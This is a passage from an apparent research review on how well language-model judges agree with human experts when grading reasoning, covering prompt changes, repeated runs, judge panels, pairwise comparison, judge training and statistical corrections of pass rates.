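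| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR Topical-Chat (dialogues) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, alpha among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646. The control edits left it at 0.572, so the gain depended on which clauses the model rewrote. But the judges' agreement with the experts did not improve, and the confidence interval rules out a gain of more than about 0.02. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by Han and Kim's criteria. Agreement fell on HealthBench, but the drop is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

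Han and Kim argue that the editing model can identify an ambiguous clause, but not which reading the human graders had in mind. In the speed-limit rubric, taking another cause into account could mean mentioning fuel prices or estimating their effect. If the editing model rewrites the clause to require only a mention, all the judges will agree, but if the experts wanted an estimate, the judges that were right before will now be wrong. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find the unclear clauses, and a small set of human scores or the graders' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

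The control edits gave slightly higher agreement with people than the targeted edits did on all three datasets, though none of the differences is clearly distinguishable from zero. A simple rewrite of the whole rubric changed agreement by less than 0.01 on every dataset.

HealthBench was a weak test because the five edited criteria applied to only 15% of the cases. None of the datasets involves causal reasoning, but an editing model would have the same problem with it if the model didn't know what experts mean by taking a cause into account.

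### Reasoning instructions and grading scales

Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, used a factorial design, which tests every combination of several changes. The judges were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each graded 153 psychology essays from three British universities with 27 prompts, which combined three options for each of three features:

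- Criteria: no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
- Calibration: no information about grades, the usual distribution of grades, or the distribution plus a warning that language models avoid extreme scores.
- Strategy: score directly, assess three aspects first, or choose a grade band and weigh the evidence for and against it.

The prompt feature that mattered most differed between judges. The choice of criteria explained 57% of the variation in error across Gemini's prompts but had no detectable effect for GPT-5.4 or Claude. Strategy explained 35% of the variation for GPT-5.4 and 32% for Claude, and calibration explained another 24% for Claude. These percentages are imprecise because each judge had only 27 prompts. The 95% interval for Gemini's 57%, for example, runs from 29% to 78%.

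The best prompt also differed between universities. At one, the most accurate of the 81 combinations of judge and prompt was Gemini scoring directly with the full rubric, the grade distribution and the warning. At another, the least accurate was Gemini with the same prompt minus the warning.

Corsi and colleagues stress the wide gap between the best and worst combinations. At the first university, the best had a root mean squared error of 5.8 marks out of 100 and the worst had 10.9. Giving every essay the average mark would have produced an error of 7.0. However, the best and worst combinations at each university used different judges, so the gap reflects the choice of model as well as the prompt. Even the best combinations reduced the squared error by only 17% to 29% compared with giving every essay the average mark.

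Asking a model for more reasoning doesn't reliably raise agreement. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, 2026) had 12 open models choose the better of two arguments on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. One prompt gave only basic instructions, one added three examples, and one told the model to think through sub-questions, such as whether the premises are enough to justify the conclusion. No combination of model and prompt had a kappa above 0.493 with the human choices. A single crowdworker had judged each pair, so it is unclear how much higher kappa could have gone. Cooper and colleagues found that extended thinking made little difference on average for the philosophical critiques described earlier.

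The range of the grading scale can change agreement. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six judges score 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Agreement (ICC) between the students' average and the judges' average was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100.

The 0-to-5 scale is a sensible default, but the evidence for it is modest. It gave the highest agreement on four of the six benchmarks, while 0 to 10 was best on MT-Bench, and each benchmark contributed only 25 items. The students changed scales along with the judges, so some of the difference may come from how people use the scales. The choice of judge mattered far more than the choice of scale. On the 0-to-5 scale, agreement with the students was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for the much smaller Mistral 7B.

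### Prompts that did help

The clearest successes come from prompts that explained how experts apply their standards. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, review research in which four older models rated the relationship between counsellor and client in 859 text-based therapy sessions. Detailed guidelines describing what each score looks like in a conversation raised the average correlation with human ratings by a relative 24%. The improvement was largest on the subtle question of whether the counsellor and client liked each other, where GPT-4's correlation rose by 76%. A relative increase that large can start from a low base. For example, a correlation that rose from 0.25 to 0.44 would have increased by 76%.

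In the same review, a GPT-4o judge of medical answers had an average error of 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 3 with the first prompt. The error fell to 0.94 with expert-graded examples and to 0.62 with scoring guidelines. One reviewer's scores served as the standard, so the prompt may have captured that reviewer's habits along with the medical criteria. But in another study in the review, examples made GPT-4o worse at judging summaries of patient records.

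A third case is closer to grading reasoning. In *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o scored school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. With a rubric, graded examples and repeated scoring to check consistency, its kappa with human graders was between 0.73 and 0.75. When the researchers removed both the context in the prompts and human oversight, kappa fell to −0.05. Because they made both changes together, we can't tell how much of the fall came from the prompt. A person overseeing the scoring might notice early that a judge has misunderstood the task.

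### What a prompt can and can't supply

Prompt changes probably often fail because a prompt can describe what the experts want, but can't give the judge a skill it lacks or make the experts agree with each other. If so, of the five causes of low agreement in the previous section, a better prompt would mostly help with unclear standards, and with missing knowledge if it includes a correct answer.

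Many of the results fit the explanation that prompt changes help when they add information about the human graders' standard. The therapy guidelines, the graded medical examples and the context for the students' work all carried information from people who knew the standard, as did the sample solution and grading scheme that nearly doubled GPT-5's agreement with graders of German criminal law exams. The edits that Han and Kim tested contained no information from the human graders, and RAND's rewritten rubrics added none beyond what was in the original. Neither approach reliably raised the model judges' agreement with people.

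Some evidence also suggests that prompts can't give a judge skill it lacks. The mathematics judges overrated flawed work despite detailed marking schemes, and rubrics barely helped Gemini 3.1 Pro catch the planted reasoning failures in REFLECT. Worked examples prevented only some of the bad verdicts on philosophical critiques. However, information and skill are hard to separate, since an expert's answer in the prompt can make up for a judge's inability to solve a finance problem.

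The evidence on consensus among annotators is weaker. Huynh and colleagues found that both judges agreed more with people's overall instruction-following scores when all three annotators gave the same score. On the essays, the difference was statistically significant for only one of the three writing tasks. Easy cases could also produce this pattern, since both people and judges are more likely to get them right.

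A prompt can also help by removing obstacles to a skill the judge already has. Putting each question in a separate call gives the judge no new information about what people want, yet it raised tau on the instruction-following task from 0.17 to about 0.45. The original format had evidently kept the judges from using that skill. Han and Kim describe a similar problem with a criterion that a response meets only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response had failed this test, then marked the criterion as met. Clearer wording could fix such an error without adding to the judge's medical knowledge.

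In the psychology study, including the full rubric in the prompt had no detectable effect on GPT-5.4 or Claude. This is harder to explain, because the rubric is the most direct statement of what the examiners were supposed to look for. Perhaps those models could already predict fairly well what British examiners reward, or perhaps the examiners didn't follow their rubrics closely. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

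### Overfitting to a small set of graded answers

Researchers usually improve a prompt by running the judge on answers that experts have graded, then adding instructions to fix the disagreements. After enough rounds, the prompt may overfit to the quirks of those answers, which makes agreement look higher than it will be on new ones.

Suppose the speed-limit judge gives the comparison point to three answers that mention the neighbouring city only in passing. The researcher adds a rule that an answer must state the neighbouring city's figures to earn the point. The rule corrects all three scores, but in the next batch it makes the judge mark down answers that make the comparison properly without figures.

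Overfitting can happen even if none of the revisions has any effect. If 20 versions of a prompt would all match the experts on 70% of answers in the long run, their results on a sample of 50 answers would still vary by chance. The best version would match on about 82% if their errors were independent. With a sample of 500, it would match on about 74%. In practice the versions would share many errors, which would make the apparent improvement smaller.

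The remedy is to test the final prompt on held-out answers, meaning graded answers that played no part in writing it. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* with a prompt for judging whether generated sentences were faithful to the data behind them. They repeatedly revised the prompt while running it with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview on 540 outputs they had graded themselves. They then tested the finished prompt with several judge models on those outputs and on 108 held-out ones. The table shows weighted kappa with the human scores.

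| Judge | 540 outputs used for tuning | 108 held-out outputs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 0.755 |

Agreement fell sharply on the held-out outputs only for DeepSeek, the judge the researchers had tuned the prompt for. They hadn't used the other judges when revising it, so they couldn't have fitted it to those judges' mistakes. The other judges' stable results suggest that the held-out outputs weren't just harder to grade. Some of DeepSeek's fall may be chance, since its exact agreement dropped only from 54.8% to 48.1%. Every other judge also did better with the prompt than DeepSeek did, so changing the model raised agreement more than revising the prompt did.

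Automatic optimisers carry the same risk, because they try many prompts and keep the one with the best score. Dev and colleagues think this is why DSPy did so badly in their tests. It had tuned its prompts on answers that one model wrote to match a target score and another model graded. Those answers may have been very different from the real ones.

Optimisers can do better with real human scores. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) used five optimisers to update the prompts of two judges that rated chatbot conversations for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Each optimiser could use only conversations that the judge had already scored, so every new prompt was tested on conversations it hadn't been tuned on. The updates could restore agreement after the mix of conversations changed, but no optimiser or update schedule was best in every setting. *PromptOps* also cites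 evidence that fixing a judge's known failures can make it worse on cases it used to handle well, so a test should include both kinds of case.

A held-out set can be too small to show whether a prompt change helped. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes adding examples from 20 graded samples to a judge's prompt. On the ten held-out samples, the judge's agreement score rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Graders could give 0, 0.5 or 1 on each dimension, so the whole improvement is equivalent to a half-point change in about one score per dimension.

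If the split puts answers to the same question in both sets, a rule that fits only that question will seem to work on new material. Han and Kim avoided this by keeping all the summaries of an article, and all the replies in a conversation, in the same set. A held-out set also works as a test only once. If a researcher revises the prompt after seeing the result, those answers have become part of the tuning, and the next version needs fresh ones. Corsi and colleagues have kept back 611 essays for this purpose, four times as many as they used to compare the prompts.

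## What raises agreement when a better prompt does not?

A better prompt can specify what the experts want, and a correct reference answer can make up for much of the knowledge a judge lacks. Neither does much to reduce random variation in scores or correct bad reasoning from good information. Researchers have tried to fix those problems by collecting more scores, changing the model, asking for a different kind of judgment, or retraining the judge.

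### Grading the same answer several times

When a judge grades an answer twice, it often gives two different scores. Averaging several runs shrinks this noise but does nothing about an error that the judge repeats in every run:

average squared error = (repeated error)² + noise variance / number of runs

Suppose a judge's scores for an answer average 0.6 points above the expert's score, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The typical error of a single run is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1 point. Averaging four runs reduces it to 0.72 points and averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.63, but averaging more runs can't bring it below 0.6.

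A majority vote can make a repeated error more likely. The terse answer about the speed limit deserves a 3, because it never explains why slower traffic would mean fewer accidents. If a judge overlooks that gap and gives a 4 in 80% of its runs, a single run is right 20% of the time, but the majority of five runs is right only about 6% of the time.

Averaging a judge's scores over several runs helps more when the judge is noisier. Suppose two judges' single-run scores each correlate at 0.50 with experts' scores. One judge is as noisy as GPT-4o-mini was in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, with an ICC of 0.58 across runs, and the other has an ICC of 0.95. Averaging eight runs would raise the first judge's correlation to 0.63 but the second's only to 0.51. A few repeat runs on the same answers are therefore enough to tell whether averaging is worth paying for.

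*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, April 2026) compared averaging with four other techniques. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off, scored four answers to each of 1,753 questions from 1 to 10. The model got a question right only if it scored the best answer higher than each of the other three.

| Technique | Accuracy | Cost compared with one run |
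|---|---|---|
| One run with the standard prompt | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| One-sentence criterion for the type of question | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Average of eight runs | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Criterion and eight runs | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Example of a scored answer, eight runs | 81.7% | 5.6 |
| Extra GPT-5.4 runs only where GPT-5.4 mini's scores varied | 74.9% | 1.6 |
| Blend of scores from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs each | 80.2% | 6.1 |

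Averaging and the criterion gave nearly all the gain. For maths, the criterion had the judge focus on whether the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the final answer accurate. It raised accuracy on maths from 61.2% to 73.2% with one run, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Lail had fixed the wording of all the criteria before running anything, so the gain doesn't come from picking the best of many prompts. The blend of two models was 83.2% accurate on the full dataset, which included the questions used to tune it, but it was less accurate than plain averaging on held-out questions.

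Much of the gain from averaging came from breaking ties, which counted as wrong. One run left 353 ties and eight runs left 77. Judging by these counts, a wrong answer won outright on about 8% of questions with one run and about 14% with eight. If every tie was between the best answer and one other, breaking ties by coin toss would have given an accuracy of about 82% with one run and 84% with eight. So averaging may add closer to 2 points than 10 for anyone who has another way to break ties.

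The same caution applies to Lail's results for cheaper models, which improved even more. Eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2%, at 1.2 times the cost of one run of GPT-5.4. Three runs gave about 70% of the full model's gain. The test also measured whether the judge could find the best of four answers, so it doesn't show how much closer averaging brings a judge's scores to experts' scores.

### Panels of different judges

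A panel should do better than repeated runs of one judge if its members make different mistakes. If each of k judges has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges correlate at ρ, then:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k

A five-judge panel has a fifth of a single judge's variance if the judges' errors are uncorrelated, but 60% of it if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more judges can never bring the variance below 50% of a single judge's. The table shows how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to.

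| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 5 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The formula covers only errors that vary from answer to answer. If every judge on the panel scores half a point too high, the average will also be half a point too high.

The audit *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) measured how correlated the errors are. It first collected repeated votes from single models on LLMBar, a deliberately tricky set of 419 answer pairs. Errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for four Qwen3 models and at 0.66 to 0.71 for four MiniMax models. According to the table, five votes from a Qwen3 model are worth barely more than one.

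Voting did little for accuracy. Qwen3 1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. But that judge is a poor test of voting because it was wrong more than half the time. If its votes had been independent and equally likely to be right on every pair, taking a majority of five would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%.

A better sign of the problem is that predictions assuming independent votes missed the actual accuracy of panels of repeated votes by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, a broader dataset. Predictions that allowed for correlation missed by 0.8 and 0.4 points. These predictions used a formula for votes instead of scores, and their close fit is not surprising because Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation from the same votes. Panels of different models also did worse than independence would predict. The judges all had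 the same prompt, which may have led them to make the same mistakes.

Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts for up to three rounds. When the weakest judge debated a strong one, accuracy rose by about 30 points between the first round and the last. But the pair of Qwen3 4B and GLM-5.1 ended at 89.7%, while GLM-5.1 alone reached 90.0% with less computation. The software also recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it couldn't read a judge's opening verdict, and didn't count these cases, so some of the apparent improvement may not come from debate.

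A panel member's independence can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose a judge's errors have a variance of 1. Averaging its scores with those of an equally accurate judge reduces the variance only to 0.95 if their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging them instead with those of a worse judge, whose errors have a variance of 1.44 but a correlation of 0.3 with the first judge's, reduces it to 0.79. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that fits this pattern, in which combining models wasn't enough by itself, but combining two models with opposite biases improved the results.

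Agreement within a panel doesn't show that it has the right mix of judges. In another study that Baumartz and colleagues cite, four models grading short answers agreed moderately with human graders and much more with each other. Clarifying a rubric can bring judges closer together without bringing them closer to people, as the previous section described. The averaged scores of the 15 strongest judges of debate speeches ranked the speeches no better than GPT-4.1's scores alone.

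Researchers can check whether a panel is worth its cost by subtracting the average score of several experts from each judge's score and correlating the differences between judges. Averaging several experts matters because a single expert's random errors would enter every judge's difference and make the judges' errors look more correlated than they are.

### Choosing a different judge for each criterion

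Researchers can use whichever judge does best on each criterion instead of pooling several judges. The largest model is not always the right choice. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, replacing Qwen3 1.7B with Qwen3 32B raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 67.8%, but accuracy on PandaLM hardly changed (77.9% and 76.9%). A different model came first on each of the three sets of paired answers.

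Baumartz and colleagues applied this approach to critical online reasoning, the ability to find information online, assess it and reason from it. They used 631 answers by German students to eight tasks in economics and medicine. The economics tasks asked for arguments for and against proposals such as a municipal wind park. Two to five trained raters had graded each answer.

The researchers tested 15 open models with many prompts, for a total of 523 combinations of model, prompt and task. They replaced one human rater at a time with a model judge and checked whether the group's alpha fell. Their "ensemble" uses the best combination of model and prompt for each criterion rather than pooling votes.

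For 91 of the 103 criteria, at least one combination could replace a rater without lowering alpha. The table covers the economics tasks in the main experiment, with results for each criterion averaged over the tasks that used it.

| Criterion | Alpha among human raters | Highest alpha with a judge replacing one rater |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence (0–3) | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Sound economic argument (yes or no) | 0.30 | 0.49 |
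| Number of arguments (0–4) | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Arguments for and against (yes or no) | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Clear conclusion (yes or no) | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Refers to the problem (yes or no) | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Serious attempt at the task (yes or no) | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Total score | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The judges failed on the criterion that looks easiest, whether the student's answer was a serious attempt. In seven of the eight tasks, every judge rating in the main experiment accepted the answer as serious, while the human raters rejected about 6% overall. The judges' results on the reasoning criteria look good, but the human raters agreed with each other so little on those criteria that a judge could easily match them.

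The gains in the right-hand column are also too optimistic. For each criterion, Baumartz and colleagues picked the best of about 50 combinations and measured it on the same answers they had used to pick it, the kind of overfitting described in the previous section. Only 14.6% of the 20,464 replacements they tested left alpha at least as high as before. They call their results best-case for this reason.

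Replacing an unusual rater with a judge can also raise alpha, even if the judge isn't very good. When raters graded whether students reached a clear conclusion about personalised nudges to save energy, alpha was 0.04, apparently because one rater graded differently from the rest. It rose to 0.47 when a judge replaced one of the raters. Removing the unusual rater might have produced much of that increase without a judge.

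When the researchers replaced two human raters with models, the number of criteria on which alpha didn't fall rose to 93. This is only weak evidence that more judges are better, because two models tend to agree with each other. That raises the group's alpha even if neither model agrees more with the remaining people.

Larger models tended to do better, and size seemed to matter more than prompt design. Llama 3.3 70B came first most often. Models specialised in medicine and finance showed no advantage, but at 4 and 8 billion parameters they were also among the smallest, so the study can't separate the effect of specialisation from that of size.

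Choosing a judge for each criterion takes little extra work once experts have graded enough answers. To find out how well the choice works, researchers need to pick the judges on some of the graded answers and measure agreement on the rest.

### Dropping the criteria that judges can't score

Removing criteria that judges score inconsistently also raises agreement. This makes sense if a criterion is badly worded or adds nothing to the others. But it raises agreement by making the test easier, without improving the judge.

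Suppose a judge matches the experts on 90% of answers for the mechanism point in the speed-limit rubric, 85% for alternative causes, 80% for the comparison group and 60% for the strength of the conclusion. Dropping the last criterion raises average agreement from 79% to 85%, but the fluent answer then loses nothing for claiming that the figures "prove" the limit worked. Its score rises from 1 out of 4 to 1 out of 3, while the terse answer's falls from 3 out of 4 to 2 out of 3. The gap between the scores of a bad causal argument and a decent one therefore shrinks from 50 percentage points to 33.

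The criteria that judges find hardest often require the most expertise, such as whether a proposed experiment would settle a question. Removing them could leave a rubric that mostly rewards caveats and complete sections. A fairer test compares the judge's total on the shortened rubric with the experts' total on the full one, so that any information lost by removing criteria counts against the shortened rubric. Experts can keep grading any important criterion that the judge can't score.

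### Comparing arguments in pairs

Asking which of two arguments is better avoids some problems with scales, because a judge that is equally lenient towards both can still pick the right one. A statistical model can then turn many such comparisons into a ranking. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength, γ:

probability that argument A beats argument B = γ(A) / (γ(A) + γ(B))

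If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, A should win 75% of the time. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts, so a few mistaken verdicts about one argument have a limited effect.

Ocampo and colleagues used this method in their May 2026 study of argument quality. The 12 open models compared 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics. Comparing every pair of arguments on the same topic would have taken over 41,000 comparisons in total, but the study used only 13,952, with each argument appearing in about 22. Each model judged each selected pair three times, and the majority verdict counted.

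The best judge, Llama 3.3 70B with three worked examples, produced a ranking that had a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking. It matched 53% of the individual human verdicts, compared with the 47% it would have matched by always giving the most common verdict.

The kappa of 0.493 in the previous section makes this judge look better than it was. In the study's calculations, a judge that always gave the most common verdict had a kappa of 0.41 to 0.44, and one that gave random verdicts had 0.29. Ordinary kappa would be about 0 in both cases, so the study's values aren't comparable with kappas elsewhere.

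The judges Olmo 2 7B and Mistral 22B matched 39% to 45% of the human verdicts, but their rankings of the arguments had correlations of about zero with the human ranking. Both tended to choose whichever argument came second, and they matched as many verdicts as they did partly because the second argument won about 40% of the time. Averaging usually makes a ranking better than the individual verdicts behind it, but here it removed agreement that came only from the order of the arguments.

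The best judge did almost equally well on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.49. Perhaps the three are equally hard to judge, or perhaps both the model and the crowdworkers mostly scored their overall impression. The prompt didn't tell the models to ignore the other two qualities when scoring one.

The study can't show that comparing arguments works better than scoring them, because the models never scored arguments one at a time. Baumartz and colleagues cite an essay-scoring study that did test this. Five models chose the better essay from each pair, and a program converted their choices into scores. In most cases, these scores agreed with human scores more than those from other prompting methods did.

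### Turning an answer into a causal graph

The quality of the writing can sway a judge that reads a whole answer at once. One alternative is to extract the causal claims first and grade those. *Enhancing Automated Grading in Science Education through LLM-Driven Causal Reasoning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried this on 1,427 handwritten answers, many with drawings, by elementary school pupils.

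Their method has four steps:

1. A model reads the task and the rubric and lists the causal links that a good answer should contain. The researchers add links from answers that teachers scored highly.
2. The model extracts the links from each pupil's answer as a graph, with concepts as points and causal claims as arrows.
3. A program calculates the share of expected links that the pupil's graph contains. It takes off marks if the answer has few of them and its wording resembles that of low-scoring answers.
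4. A small neural network combines this result with the text, the drawing and the quality of the handwriting to predict the teacher's score, from 0 to 3. The researchers first adjust the teachers' scores to remove the estimated effect of neat handwriting and clear drawings.

On the harder of two questions, about how squirrels might adapt if their land flooded and they kept living there for a million years, GPT-4o's scores were right 42.1% of the time when it graded the answers directly with a few examples. The full method, with GPT-4o extracting the graphs, was right 61.2% of the time, compared with 51.0% without the graphs, so the graphs account for about half of the improvement. Most of the rest probably comes from training the neural network on teachers' scores, which GPT-4o didn't have when it graded directly.

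The effect of the graphs is uncertain. The published percentages fit a test set of 98 answers, and if that was its size, removing the graphs led to only ten fewer correct scores. On the easier question, about what happens to squirrels when people cut down a forest, the full method scored 81.9% of answers correctly. A simple statistical model given only the scanned page reached 76.5%, because many pupils drew felled trees and wrote a word like "die". High accuracy on that question is therefore weak evidence that a method can grade causal reasoning.

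Even with more data, the method would still reward pupils for including the expected links, so a good explanation that nobody anticipated would earn little, as it might with a reference answer. A link in the graph also doesn't show whether the evidence supports it. Both speed-limit answers could produce an arrow from the lower limit to fewer accidents, although one claims proof and the other says only that the limit "may explain" part of the fall. Grading the strength of the conclusion would require the graph to record how confidently the answer states each claim and what evidence the answer gives for it.

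### Training the judge on expert scores

All of these methods leave the judge model unchanged. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to train the judge, Qwen 3.6 27B, on expert ratings of philosophical and strategic critiques from the LMCA dataset.

To get an LMCA rating, researchers usually have the model reason in writing and give a score, and they repeat this several times. This takes a lot of compute, and it is awkward for training because experts would need to write out good reasoning for each critique. The researchers had plenty of ratings but few comments, so they had the model give a single digit from 0 to 9 with no reasoning.

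They averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability that the model gave it, instead of using the single digit that the model chose. A language model calculates these probabilities before it produces each word or digit. If it gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the rating is 6 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.3 = 7.1. One run therefore gives the score that the model would average over an unlimited number of runs. Exact ties also become very unlikely. But the method requires access to the probabilities, which the developers of some commercial models don't provide.

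The researchers then trained the model to match a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. For a rating equivalent to 7, the curve might put 40% of the probability on 7, 24% each on 6 and 8, and most of the rest on 5 and 9. Training only on the average would have let a model reach 4.5, for example, by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, as if the critique had to be either worthless or excellent. The curve also penalizes a near miss much less than a large one, which is sensible because the experts aren't sure of the exact rating.

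The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways. In the main experiments, the model went through each training set three times. Its ranking error on the test critiques fell in all five splits, and training closed about half the gap between the original Qwen and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model often did as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Longer training helped much more in the one case where the researchers tried it. The table shows the ranking error on the test critiques from that split.

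| Language of the critiques | Before training | After 3 passes | After 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer run cut the error in English by about half, even though it trained on only 262 critiques, against the shorter run's 343. By the end, the model rated its training critiques almost perfectly, which can be a sign of memorisation, but its error on critiques it hadn't seen also kept falling. The result still needs repeating on the other four splits.

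Most of the improvement in the main experiments came from recognising bad critiques. On one split, Qwen overrated many worthless critiques before training, but afterwards it gave none of them 0.9 or more. This matters because a judge that sometimes gives top marks to worthless arguments is hard to use. It is still unclear how much better the model became at telling a good critique from a very good one.

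The researchers reworded the critiques and translated them into Mandarin to test whether the model had only learned what model-written text looks like. The trained model was still better than the original on the reworded critiques, and its ratings hardly changed. On the Mandarin critiques, it did worse than the original in two of the five splits after the shorter training, though the table shows a large improvement after the longer training.

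These tests rule out that the model only learned particular English phrases, but they do not rule out that it relies on cues that survive rewording and translation. A stronger test would include sound critiques written by models and worthless ones written by people, in equal numbers, so that guessing the author would not help.

The main limit is that Emery Cooper rated nearly all of LMCA, so a judge trained on it learns her standards along with the quality of the arguments. Lower error on the test critiques mostly means closer agreement with her. To test for this, other experts could rate the same critiques without seeing her scores. If the trained judge also agrees with them more closely than the original judge did, it has probably learned something that experts share.

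## What can the scores of an imperfect judge be used for?

Even a judge trained on expert scores makes mistakes, and how much harm those mistakes do depends on how people use the scores. A judge used to compare systems needs to agree with experts on each system's average score, while one used for grading or training needs to agree with them on individual answers. In training, the judge also needs to keep agreeing with experts as the model's answers change.

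### Correcting an average score

Judges often agree with experts more on systems' averages than on single answers, as they did in the experiment-planning benchmark. But an average can still be biased. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers (those that experts would pass) and 30% of bad ones, and it reports a pass rate of 66% for some system. That figure mixes deserved and undeserved passes:

reported pass rate = 0.90 × true pass rate + 0.30 × (1 − true pass rate)

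Solving for the true pass rate gives (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.60, or 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Without it, this judge's scores are too high for any system whose true pass rate is below 75% and too low for any system above that. A true gap of 10 points between two systems also shows up as only 6.

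The error rates have to come from answers that both the experts and the judge have graded, and that sample is usually small. Suppose the judge grades 10,000 answers and experts grade a random 200 of them. The table shows the typical 95% confidence interval for the pass rate when its true value is 60%.

| Method | Typical interval |
|---|---|
| Judge's reported pass rate | 65% to 67% |
| Correction with the judge's error rates | 51% to 69% |
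| The 200 expert grades alone | 53% to 67% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 55% to 65% |

The uncorrected interval is narrow but misses the true value. The corrected interval is wide because the sample contains only about 120 good answers and 80 bad ones, which leaves both error rates uncertain, and dividing by 0.60 magnifies that uncertainty. Having the judge grade millions more answers would barely narrow the corrected interval.

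In this example, the researchers would do better to ignore the judge and average the 200 expert grades. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge equally accurate on good and bad answers, the correction is worth using only if that accuracy is above about 85% and the true pass rate isn't too close to 0 or 100%. A judge that was right 95% of the time would give an interval about half as wide as the one from the expert grades alone. None of the seven judges they tested on users' votes between chatbots was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

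Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, starts from the expert grades and uses the judge to adjust them:

estimate = experts' average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

If the sample happens to contain unusually bad answers, the judge's average on it is also low, and the second term raises the estimate to compensate. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts'. It is about 0.63 in the example, where the method makes 200 expert grades as informative as about 320. With a useless judge, λ is about 0 and the estimate is the experts' average.

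However, this method needs the expert-graded sample to resemble the answers being evaluated. Suppose the experts had graded an older set in which 75% of answers were good. The judge's average on that set would be exactly right, because its two kinds of error cancel out at 75%. The simplest version of the method, with λ set to 1, would then leave the reported 66% uncorrected. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 60%, because it requires only that the two error rates stay the same.

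According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assume that the choice of answers for experts to grade doesn't depend on earlier results. A researcher who keeps asking experts about whichever two models look closest breaks that assumption and needs an extended version of the method.

### When the judge's error rates differ between systems

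Reusing one set of judge error rates for several systems saves a lot of expert time, but it can make a comparison worse. Suppose systems A and B both have a true pass rate of 60%, and the judge passes 90% of each system's good answers. It also passes 30% of A's bad answers but 45% of B's, because B writes more fluently. The reported pass rates are then 66% for A and 72% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 60% and 70%, which widens the false gap from 6 points to 10.

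This happened in a test in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026). Mistral Large judged the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's reported scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
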